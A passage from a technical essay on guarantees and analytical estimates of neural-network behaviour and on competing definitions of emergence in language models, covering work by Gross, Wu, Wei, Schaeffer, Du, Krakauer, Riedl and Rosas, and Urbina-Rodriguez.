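The cubic proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation that brute force does, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proofs guarantee much lower accuracy because they use worst-case values for everything they don't calculate.

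The averaging trick reduces one kind of excessive pessimism in lower bounds. Suppose a logit is the sum of y and −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but minimizing each term separately gives 0 for y and −10 for −y, as if y could have two values at once. This proves only that the sum is at least −10. The trick moves the average of one term into the other before taking the minima, so most of the dependence on y stays in one term.

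### How small errors ruin a short proof

Short proofs also replace complicated matrices with simple ones and bound the difference between them. In these models, the table of attention scores for every pair of numbers is nearly a single pattern, in which scores rise with the size of the number attended to. This pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next one by the usual measure. Among models with proofs of the same length, those that fitted the simple description more closely also had better guarantees.

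The attention table is a product of several matrices, and a still shorter proof would simplify each of them before multiplying. The error in each matrix is small. But unless the proof accounts for how the errors combine, it must allow for the worst case, and the resulting limit on the total error is so many orders of magnitude above the real error that the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and regard them as a key obstacle.

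Random matrices show how quickly this happens. A large random matrix scaled to preserve the length of a typical vector still doubles the length of vectors in a few directions. Applying ten such matrices in a row leaves a typical error about as long as it was, and stretches any vector at most about fivefold. But a proof that uses only the largest stretch of each matrix has to allow for a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Multiplying the matrices together first would remove most of the excess but make the proof longer.

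Gross and colleagues tested their approach on another 604 models and confirmed that it works for other values of K. They leave MLPs, normalisation and larger models to future work. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't build up, and suggest, as one remedy, giving up certainty and reasoning about typical errors instead of the worst ones.

### The average of a nonlinear unit

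Reasoning about typical cases can be very precise, even for a nonlinear function. Suppose the input z of a single ReLU unit follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Negative inputs contribute nothing to the average output, so it is

∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40

The integral is easy because the derivative of −e^(−z²/2) is z · e^(−z²/2). We get the average to as many digits as we like without sampling any inputs. Sampling would take about 3,400 random inputs for a typical error of 0.01, and about 340,000 for 0.001.

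Nonlinearity does make one difference here. For a linear function, the average output is the function's value at the average input. The average input is 0 and ReLU(0) is 0, so the same shortcut would give 0 instead of 0.40. We need to know how widely the inputs vary as well as their average. If the input is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output is

μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of the given point.

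A second layer is harder. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal inputs, and let a second-layer unit receive

s = ReLU(z₁) − 2 ReLU(z₂)

The average of s is exactly 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. If the unit applies another ReLU, its average output depends on the whole distribution of s, which isn't normal because s is exactly 0 a quarter of the time. Treating s as normal with the correct mean and variance gives an average output of about 0.35, but the true value is about 0.25. A sum of several hundred such terms with weights of similar size would usually be much closer to normal, so the normal approximation suits wide networks better than narrow ones.

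### Following distributions through a network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, 2026) extends this calculation to networks with several layers. It aims to calculate the average output of one particular network from its weights, when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The networks are plain MLPs with random weights and no attention.

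A simple version of their algorithm keeps track of the average of each neuron and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much two neurons vary together:

1. It starts with averages of 0, variances of 1 and no covariance between different inputs.
2. At a weight matrix W, the vector of averages μ becomes Wμ, and the table of covariances Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Both formulas are exact.
3. At the activation functions, it treats the neurons' values as jointly normal and calculates the new averages and variances with formulas like the one for a single ReLU unit. A simpler approximation gives the covariances.
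4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to the last matrix and returns the averages.

The approximation in step 3 works well when neurons are only weakly related. If two neurons have mean 0, variance 1 and a covariance of 0.1, the approximation gives a covariance of 0.025 after ReLU, and the exact value is 0.0258.

More accurate versions also track cumulants above the second order, which are all zero for a normal distribution and so describe how a distribution departs from one. The third-order cumulants, for example, include one for every group of three neurons. If K is the highest order the algorithm tracks and n is the width of the network, the mean squared error of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. When K is 3, doubling the width of a sufficiently wide network therefore cuts the error to an eighth. The computation required rises steeply with K, but storing the cumulants more compactly reduces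 it by a factor of about n when K is at least 3.

Wu and colleagues compared this with sampling. One run of the network takes about n² operations, and reaching a typical error of ε takes about 1/ε² runs, so sampling takes about n²/ε² operations in total. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough ε, their method takes about n/ε² operations. For sufficiently wide networks, it is faster than sampling by a factor that grows with the width. The guarantee is an average over random weights, and the proof covers polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU.

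In their experiments on ReLU networks with a width of 256 and two hidden layers, the squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. Networks with GELU and another common activation function gave similar results. However, the comparison counts operations rather than running time, and the researchers acknowledge that steps accounting for few of the operations take up most of their program's running time.

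The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers replaced the last activation function with a test of whether a neuron's input exceeded 3, so the average output became the probability that it did. Using about as many operations as 5,695 sample runs, they estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. That many sample runs would miss such an event 99% of the time and give an estimate of zero.

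If Havlík's "analytical way" from neurons to behaviour includes calculating averages, these networks are a counterexample to the claim that nonlinear interactions rule it out. All their hidden neurons are nonlinear, and the calculation uses only the weights and a description of the inputs.

### From random networks to language models

The method doesn't yet work for very deep networks. Its error grows with the number of layers, while the error of sampling does not. For networks with eight hidden layers and a width of 256, the most elaborate version was worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues believe a method without this weakness exists, but they haven't found one.

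Narrow networks are also an open problem. The approximations improve as layers get wider, so at a fixed width, more computation is not guaranteed to bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. In narrow networks with many layers, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimates worse.

The most serious gap for language models is that the guarantees rely on weights drawn independently at random, while training gives weights structure. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights became less random as training went on. They expect a method for trained networks to need information about the training process, so that it can treat part of the weights as structure and the rest as noise.

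The algorithm is also hard to apply to language models because it starts from an exact mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for a normal distribution but not for the texts people write. Wu and colleagues conjecture that reasoning from a network's weights and training history can match any other way of estimating its average behaviour. They call the conjecture bold because it would mean, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

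### One output, an average or a guarantee

A single ReLU unit allows all three kinds of prediction. If its input is 1.3, its output is 1.3. Its average output over standard normal inputs is about 0.40, and its output is never negative. Knowing the average doesn't help much in predicting a particular output, since the output is 0 half the time. The guarantee that the output is never negative implies only that the average is at least 0.

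In a language model, single outputs, averages for common behaviors and the probabilities of rare events differ greatly in how hard they are to predict. Running the model gives a single output exactly, so features are useful for explaining that output or predicting the effect of a change, not for finding it with less computation. Averages for common behaviors are easy to estimate by sampling, because the accuracy depends on the number of prompts, not the size of the model. With 10,000 random prompts, a company can estimate its chatbot's refusal rate to within about one percentage point. Analytical estimates would be most valuable for events too rare to turn up in a sample, but Wu and colleagues can so far make them only for random networks.

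Sampling can't provide a guarantee, and Katz and colleagues' result suggests that no general method will find one quickly in every case. For the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, a few thousand random tests would estimate the accuracy much more closely than the compact proofs do. The 70% or 95% in those proofs is lower than the true accuracy, but the accuracy is guaranteed to be at least that high.

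## Can emergence be defined for a language model?

Many definitions of emergence apply to almost everything. If a system is emergent whenever the effects of its parts don't simply add together, the two-neuron network for exclusive-or is emergent. Under Wimsatt's definition, a property is emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, which excludes few properties besides mass. CSET says it is hard to think of a system without emergence, and quotes Bedau calling it "the rule rather than the exception".

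Defining emergence as surprise has a different drawback, because what surprises one person may not surprise another. The output of the same exclusive-or network surprises someone who expects the inputs' effects to add up, but not someone who has seen the four-row table.

A useful definition of emergence should exclude some systems, give the same result no matter who applies it, and refer to something researchers can measure. The main candidates for language models are based on sudden improvement as models get larger, simpler descriptions that still predict a model's behavior, or information that a model's parts carry only in combination.

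### Abilities that small models lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. They add that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores alone would not predict such an ability. In their examples, scores stay close to random guessing while training computation grows by several orders of magnitude, and then rise well above chance.

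One example is a test of word meaning in context. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general kind with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance, so more scale was enough.

The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Simple arithmetic appeared at 13 billion parameters in the GPT-3 family and at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA family. In 2022, prompting a model to write out its reasoning helped only once the model had around 100 billion parameters, but some reasoning models now have 1.5 billion, such as the draft model in Meng's experiment.

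Their formal definition doesn't mention suddenness, although they assume it in their discussion. CSET observes that professional basketball players also have abilities they lacked at age five, but gained them through many small improvements. If gradual improvement counts as emergence, the definition covers nearly everything that larger models do better. Otherwise, calling an ability emergent requires showing that it improved suddenly.

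### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come mostly from the choice of metric. Suppose that the probability p of getting one token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters N. They illustrate this with

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is positive and α is negative. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of the answer are right, and errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is p to the power L. For an answer of five tokens:

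| Probability of getting one token right | Probability of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount in every row, but three quarters of the rise in the all-or-nothing score comes after p passes 0.7.

A small test makes the jump look sharper. If a model gets each token right 20% of the time, it gets all five right about once in 3,000 attempts. On a test with 1,000 questions it will most likely score zero, as if it couldn't do the task.

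Schaeffer and colleagues tested both effects on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The apparent jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wholly correct answers. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

They also examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Emergent abilities appeared under only 4 of its 39 preferred metrics, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of these abilities. They also made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing similarly harsh metrics.

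The calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which they acknowledge isn't really true. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, the all-or-nothing score equals p, so its curve bends no more than p's does.

How sudden an improvement looks also depends on which model sizes were tested. In an example from *Large Language Models and Emergence*, models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition. If each answer had three digits and errors were independent, the models would have got 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. The biggest improvement is between the last two models, which differ in size by a factor of 13, so we can't tell how sudden it was.

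Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that larger models gave the correct answers steadily higher probabilities even while their scores stayed near chance. But they didn't think this explained why the scores rose when they did, or let anyone predict the model size at which they would rise. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters in practice, since a calculator that gets only most of the digits right isn't much use.

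### Thresholds in the training loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by pre-training loss instead of size. The loss is the natural logarithm of the model's perplexity on the training text. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions.

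Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the test sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 (a perplexity of about 9), then began to rise without a jump.

Du and colleagues then tested whether the threshold came from the metric. They repeated the analysis for the exam questions with two continuous metrics, and the threshold remained. One metric was the probability the model gave to the right answer. The other was the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better.

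The Brier score started to fall before the threshold, but this wasn't progress on the task. A model that can't tell which of four options is right and puts 100% on one at random scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. If it switches to putting 25% on each option, its score improves to 0.75, although it still can't tell which is right. In the experiment, the score didn't fall below 0.75 until the threshold. A smoothly improving Brier score therefore doesn't by itself show that an ability is growing smoothly. Havlík similarly concludes that we have to interpret a metric relative to a baseline such as guessing.

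On this basis, Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This definition depends less on the metric, but the loss itself depends on the training text and how the tokenizer splits it. A loss threshold of 2.2 in their models therefore can't be applied directly to models trained on other data.

Researchers still dispute whether abilities emerge suddenly. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey*, list several tasks, including French-English translation, where scores jumped even under metrics that give partial credit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, such as word length, change abruptly together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as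 contested.

### Larger models are not made of smaller ones

Researchers could settle this dispute and still not know whether a model is the sum of its parts, because Wei, Schaeffer, Du and their colleagues compare models of different sizes or at different stages of training. A model with 13 billion parameters is not a part of one with 175 billion, because each has its own separately trained weights.

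Public discussion has mixed up the two questions. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article about Schaeffer's work, says in its subheading that language models "are not greater than the sum of their parts". Schaeffer makes a similar remark in the article, although the experiments didn't compare any model with its parts.

An ability can appear suddenly even in an additive system. If each cable of a bridge supports one tonne and their strengths add, the bridge can't carry a ten-tonne lorry until it has a tenth cable. Conversely, smooth growth doesn't imply additivity. The area of a rectangle grows smoothly with its sides, but it is their product, so no share of it can be attributed to the width alone.

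CSET distinguishes the two meanings. It regards every ability of a neural network as emergent in the older, part-and-whole sense, because programmers design only the network's structure and training procedure. But this definition can't distinguish one ability from another, since it covers them all. CSET also notes that "hard to predict" doesn't mean "impossible to predict".

### A smaller description that still predicts

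*Large Language Models and Emergence*, by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, uses a stricter meaning of emergence, taken from the study of complex systems. Emergence in this sense requires a coarse-graining, which replaces many detailed variables with a few summary variables that still predict what the system will do. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from its pressure and density, and knowing each molecule's position would add almost nothing to the forecast.

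Krakauer and colleagues say that the term typically applies when at least some of the following conditions hold:

1. Scaling: adding more components of a generic kind produces a new internal organisation, which has a simple description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as when water freezes, and the new organisation calls for a new description.
3. Compression: the system forms condensed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
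4. Novel bases: the system develops a small internal "alphabet" whose elements it can combine to encode regularities.
5. Generalisation: what the system acquired for one task also lets it solve different ones.

A sudden improvement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. Ordinary linear regression can produce the same curve, although some researchers have taken it as a sign of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues find unpublished work on an image-recognition network more persuasive. In that network, the error peaked at the same time as the weights reorganised.

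For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence means that people can predict a system from something simpler, without tracking its neurons. This almost reverses the claim that language models are unpredictable because they are emergent. Havlík, by contrast, uses the term to mean that nobody can work out a model's abilities from its neurons.

Krakauer and colleagues' approach also conflicts with Bedau's definition. In the cellular automaton rule 146, blocks of cells follow a simpler rule, which is the kind of description that Krakauer and colleagues look for. But that simpler rule is a shortcut for predicting what happens to a block, so the block's fate is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

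### Knowledge in, knowledge out

Language models are a harder case than water because people train them to do what they do. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence, where simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour, from "knowledge-in" emergence, where a system absorbs structure from a complex environment. A quartz crystal produces a voltage under pressure, although nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. A language model absorbs facts and rules from an enormous amount of text during training, which adjusts each of its weights individually.

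Krakauer and colleagues leave open the possibility that trained systems can be emergent. Flocks of birds are also a knowledge-in case, since evolution shaped the birds. Each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles. But for such systems, the researchers want evidence of both the local mechanism and the large-scale property. Good test scores alone are not enough, because training might have programmed the behaviour in piece by piece.

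In the extreme case, a model that had stored a separate answer to every question on a test would get a perfect score, but there would be no smaller description of how it found the answers. Higher scores since 2025 are therefore not enough to meet this standard.

The best-known example of possible emergence in a transformer that Krakauer and colleagues discuss is OthelloGPT, which researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. The legal moves depend on the position of the pieces and whose turn it is, not on the order of the earlier moves, so a model that keeps track of the board can ignore most of the game's history. Researchers found a representation of the board in OthelloGPT's internal states. But a later study described the mechanism as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the model uses the board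 to choose its moves.

They divide claims of emergence in language models into three groups: sharp improvements with scale, abilities nobody trained for, and internal models of the world. They find the evidence provocative, especially for internal models, but incomplete for all three. They also distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which they define as the general ability to solve many problems with a few compact ideas, so a calculator can have many capabilities without being intelligent.

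The definition excludes more cases than nonlinearity does, and whether something counts as emergent doesn't depend on what anyone expected. Someone still has to decide how small the description should be and how accurately it must predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld could require an exact match for a cellular automaton, but no one can expect a few summary variables to predict a language model exactly.

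Another question is where the description comes from. Meng's draft model predicts its target's next token fairly accurately and with little compute, but this doesn't identify any summary variables inside the target. The affine maps that Hernandez and colleagues built come closer to doing so because they use the language model's own internal vectors, although each map covers only one relation.

Excluding designed systems from the definition causes another problem. Krakauer and colleagues note that all engineered systems have to make microscopic details irrelevant, yet people rarely call them emergent, because someone designed them that way. If a programmer wrote a transformer by hand with the same weights as a trained one, the two would behave identically. A definition that called only the trained one emergent would distinguish them by their history rather than by how their parts relate to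 the whole.

### Information that parts carry only together

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a criterion closer to the old saying that the whole is more than the sum of its parts. They call a system emergent only if it has synergy, meaning that its parts jointly carry information about an outcome that none of them carries alone. They argue that their criterion, unlike that of Wei and colleagues, doesn't depend on how a test scores performance.

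Let x₁ and x₂ be two parts and Y the outcome. The information that x₁ gives about Y, written I(x₁; Y), is the number of bits by which knowing x₁ reduces the uncertainty about Y. Information decomposition divides the total into four amounts:

I(x₁, x₂; Y) = redundant + unique to x₁ + unique to x₂ + synergistic

I(x₁; Y) = redundant + unique to x₁

I(x₂; Y) = redundant + unique to x₂

Redundant information is available from either part, and unique information from only one of them. If two thermometers hang in the same room, most of their information about the temperature is redundant. If one hangs inside and the other outside, each gives mostly unique information about the weather and the heating. The two halves of a torn banknote's serial number also give unique information, since each contains different digits. If two numbers are each equally likely to be odd or even, the parity of their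 sum is synergistic, because both numbers are needed to learn anything about it.

For exclusive-or with two fair, independent input bits, each input alone gives 0 bits of information about the output. Whether x₁ is 0 or 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two inputs together determine the output, so they give 1 bit, all of it synergistic.

Now let the output be the plain sum x₁ + x₂. It is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its uncertainty is

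1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits

Once we know x₁, only two equally likely sums remain, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Each input alone therefore gives 0.5 bits of information about the sum, and both together give 1.5. The separate amounts add up to only 1 bit, so there must be at least 0.5 bits of synergy. The whole provides more information than its parts do separately, even though the output is a linear function of the inputs.

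The exact amount of synergy depends on a further choice, because the three equations contain four unknowns. Solving them for synergy gives

synergistic = I(x₁, x₂; Y) − I(x₁; Y) − I(x₂; Y) + redundant

One common rule sets the redundant information equal to the smaller of I(x₁; Y) and I(x₂; Y). Riedl and Rosas describe this as an upper limit on redundancy, so it also gives an upper limit on synergy. Taking redundancy as zero gives a lower limit. With two fair, independent bits as inputs, the results in bits are:

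| Output | From x₁ alone | From x₂ alone | From both | Synergy if redundancy is zero | Synergy under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "And" (1 only if both are 1) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For "and", another method that Riedl and Rosas work through gives 0.31 bits. The most troubling row is the fourth, where the output x₁ + 2x₂ is 0, 1, 2 or 3 and so records both inputs. Most people would say that each input supplies its own bit, with no redundancy or synergy. The minimum rule gives 1 bit of each, because it compares only how much information each input provides, not whether it is the same information. Riedl and Rosas recommend testing any analysis on a case like this and also reporting results under a second measure of redundancy.

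### What synergy depends on

Whether we find synergy can depend on which parts we choose. In the exclusive-or network, the inputs have 1 bit of synergy. If we take the two neurons as the parts instead, the synergy is zero. The first neuron's value is 0, 1 or 2, and the output is 1 exactly when that value is 1, so the first neuron determines the output by itself. Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory doesn't specify the parts, the outcome or the timescale, and that researchers have to justify these choices.

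Synergy also depends on how often each input occurs. If x₁ is 1 only 10% of the time, x₂ alone gives 0.53 bits about the output of exclusive-or, because the output equals x₂ nine times out of ten. The synergy falls to 0.47 bits, although the network hasn't changed. Any statement about synergy in a language model is therefore relative to a set of prompts.

Synergy is also different from the interactions that ablation experiments measure. If the output is x₁ + x₂, the effect of setting both inputs to zero is exactly the sum of the effects of setting each to zero alone, so there is synergy but no interaction. In the earlier example of a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), the two inputs interact, but if they are always copies of the same bit, either one determines the output, so there is no synergy.

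For systems that change over time, Riedl and Rosas describe a practical test. Let V be a summary of the whole system, such as an average, and let x₁ to xₙ be its parts. The test calculates

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − [I(x₁ now; V later) + … + I(xₙ now; V later)]

A positive Ψ means the summary V predicts its own future better than the parts' separate predictions can account for. A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every part that carries it. For example, if V and ten parts are all copies of one unchanging fair bit, Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9.

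Even a simple total can pass this test. For example, suppose two cells each hold a 0 or a 1, and a rule randomly swaps their values, which leaves their sum unchanged. The sum predicts its own future perfectly, providing 1.5 bits of information, while each cell provides 0.5 bits about that future sum, so Ψ is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. Wimsatt would class this total as an aggregate, like mass, and so not as emergent.

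The number of terms in a full decomposition grows very quickly with the number of parts. Riedl and Rosas call the decomposition intractable for six or more parts, and GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Researchers who study language models therefore look at pairs of parts, or use summaries that show only whether synergy or redundancy is greater.

A definition of emergence would support predictions that "nonlinear" alone doesn't. Riedl and Rosas conjecture that models fail on questions whose answer depends on combining several facts, even if each fact is easy. Their example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking seems sensible for such a short distance, but the car has to be there too. They propose to test whether accuracy falls as the synergy in a task rises, after controlling for how difficult people find the task.

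### A synergistic core

The most detailed application to language models is by Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They studied open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, as well as DeepSeek V2 Lite, and took the following steps:

1. They gave each model prompts of six kinds, from correcting grammar to imagining a future in which people live underwater, and let it write 100 tokens.
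2. At every token, they recorded the length of each attention head's output vector. DeepSeek V2 Lite has many small MLPs called experts and uses only some of them for each token, so there they recorded the experts' outputs instead.
3. For every pair of heads, they estimated how much synergistic information persisted from one token to the next, and how much redundant information did.
4. They averaged these figures over all the pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

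Heads in the middle layers had mostly synergistic interactions, while heads in the early and late layers had mostly redundant ones. Earlier research had found a similar arrangement in the human brain, where interactions in the areas for sensation and movement are mostly redundant. In the published intermediate versions of Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the transformer's architecture alone does not produce it.

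The method ranks heads against one another, so some would come out on top even in a model with hardly any synergy. The ranking is evidence of where synergy is relatively high, but not of how much the model's behaviour depends on it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore also intervened in the models.

Removing heads in order of their synergy rank changed the models' next-token probabilities more than removing heads at random. The researchers then added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of the heads. This lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads did, and adding noise to the most redundant heads lowered it least.

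In a further experiment, they trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, training the most synergistic half outperformed training a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and training the most redundant half by about 5. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference.

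They explain this contrast by citing earlier findings that reinforcement learning helps models generalise while supervised training encourages memorisation. But the two experiments also used different training data, and each condition had only five runs. The result is suggestive, but it comes from one small model that specialises in mathematics.

The interventions show that the heads with high synergy ranks matter, but not that synergy is the reason. The comparison groups were random heads, which come from all layers, and redundant heads, which are mostly in the early and late layers, so the results could also arise if the middle layers are important for some other reason. Comparing heads with high and low synergy ranks within the same layer would help separate the two explanations.

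The measurements also leave out the direction of an output vector, which determines which tokens' logits it raises. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, but in the earlier example with "fish" and "help", the first favours "help" and the second "fish". Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. They also didn't apply the method to ordinary MLP layers, which hold a large share of a model's weights.

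An analysis of pairs can also miss synergy in larger groups. Suppose an outcome is 1 exactly when an odd number of three fair bits are 1. The three bits together determine the outcome, but any two of them give no information about it, so someone who examined only pairs would find no synergy.

Finally, two papers differ on how the study measured redundancy. In their methods section, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give a formula that takes the smaller amount of information for each possible outcome and then averages these amounts. Riedl and Rosas say the same study used the minimum rule, which compares the two overall amounts, although Rosas is a co-author of both papers. The two rules can give different results, but both give 1 bit of synergy for x₁ + 2x₂, where each input arguably supplies only its own bit. We don't know whether the synergistic core would look the same under a measure without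 this problem.

### Comparing the definitions

| What "emergent" means | What it excludes | What the verdict depends on besides the system | Can researchers measure it in a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts' effects don't add up | Additive quantities, such as mass | The choice of parts and of the quantity | Yes, by ablation |
| The result is surprising | Whatever the observer expected | The observer | Only by asking people what they expected |
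| People can derive it only by simulation (Bedau) | Anything with a shortcut | How much saving counts as a shortcut | They can refute it by finding a shortcut, but can rarely prove it |
| Larger models have it and smaller ones don't (Wei and colleagues) | Abilities that small models already have | The metric, the size of the test and the models compared | Yes |
| It appears only below some training loss (Du and colleagues) | Abilities that improve from the start | The training text and the tokens | Yes, among models trained on the same data |
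| A much smaller description still predicts the system (Krakauer and colleagues) | Systems that only their full details can predict | How small and how accurate the description must be | Only after someone finds suitable summary variables |
| The parts carry information only jointly (Riedl and Rosas) | Outcomes that single parts fully reveal | The parts, the outcome, the prompts and the measure of redundancy | For pairs or small groups |

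The last two definitions are the most promising replacements for "nonlinear", since neither means the same thing. A linear system can have synergy or a simple large-scale description, and a nonlinear system can lack synergy. But the two definitions don't apply to the same systems, and neither makes "emergent" mean "unpredictable".

Induction heads illustrate the disagreement. They let a model continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and in the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, they need two layers. This ability is therefore emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition, but someone who understands how attention heads combine could have predicted it before training any model.

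The behaviour can also be described by a short rule: find the last place where the current token occurred, and repeat what came after it. Someone who knows this rule can often predict the next token in a repeated sequence without looking at any weights. For Krakauer and colleagues, this shortcut would count in favour of calling the ability emergent, provided the model's internal workings match the rule, while for Bedau it would count against.
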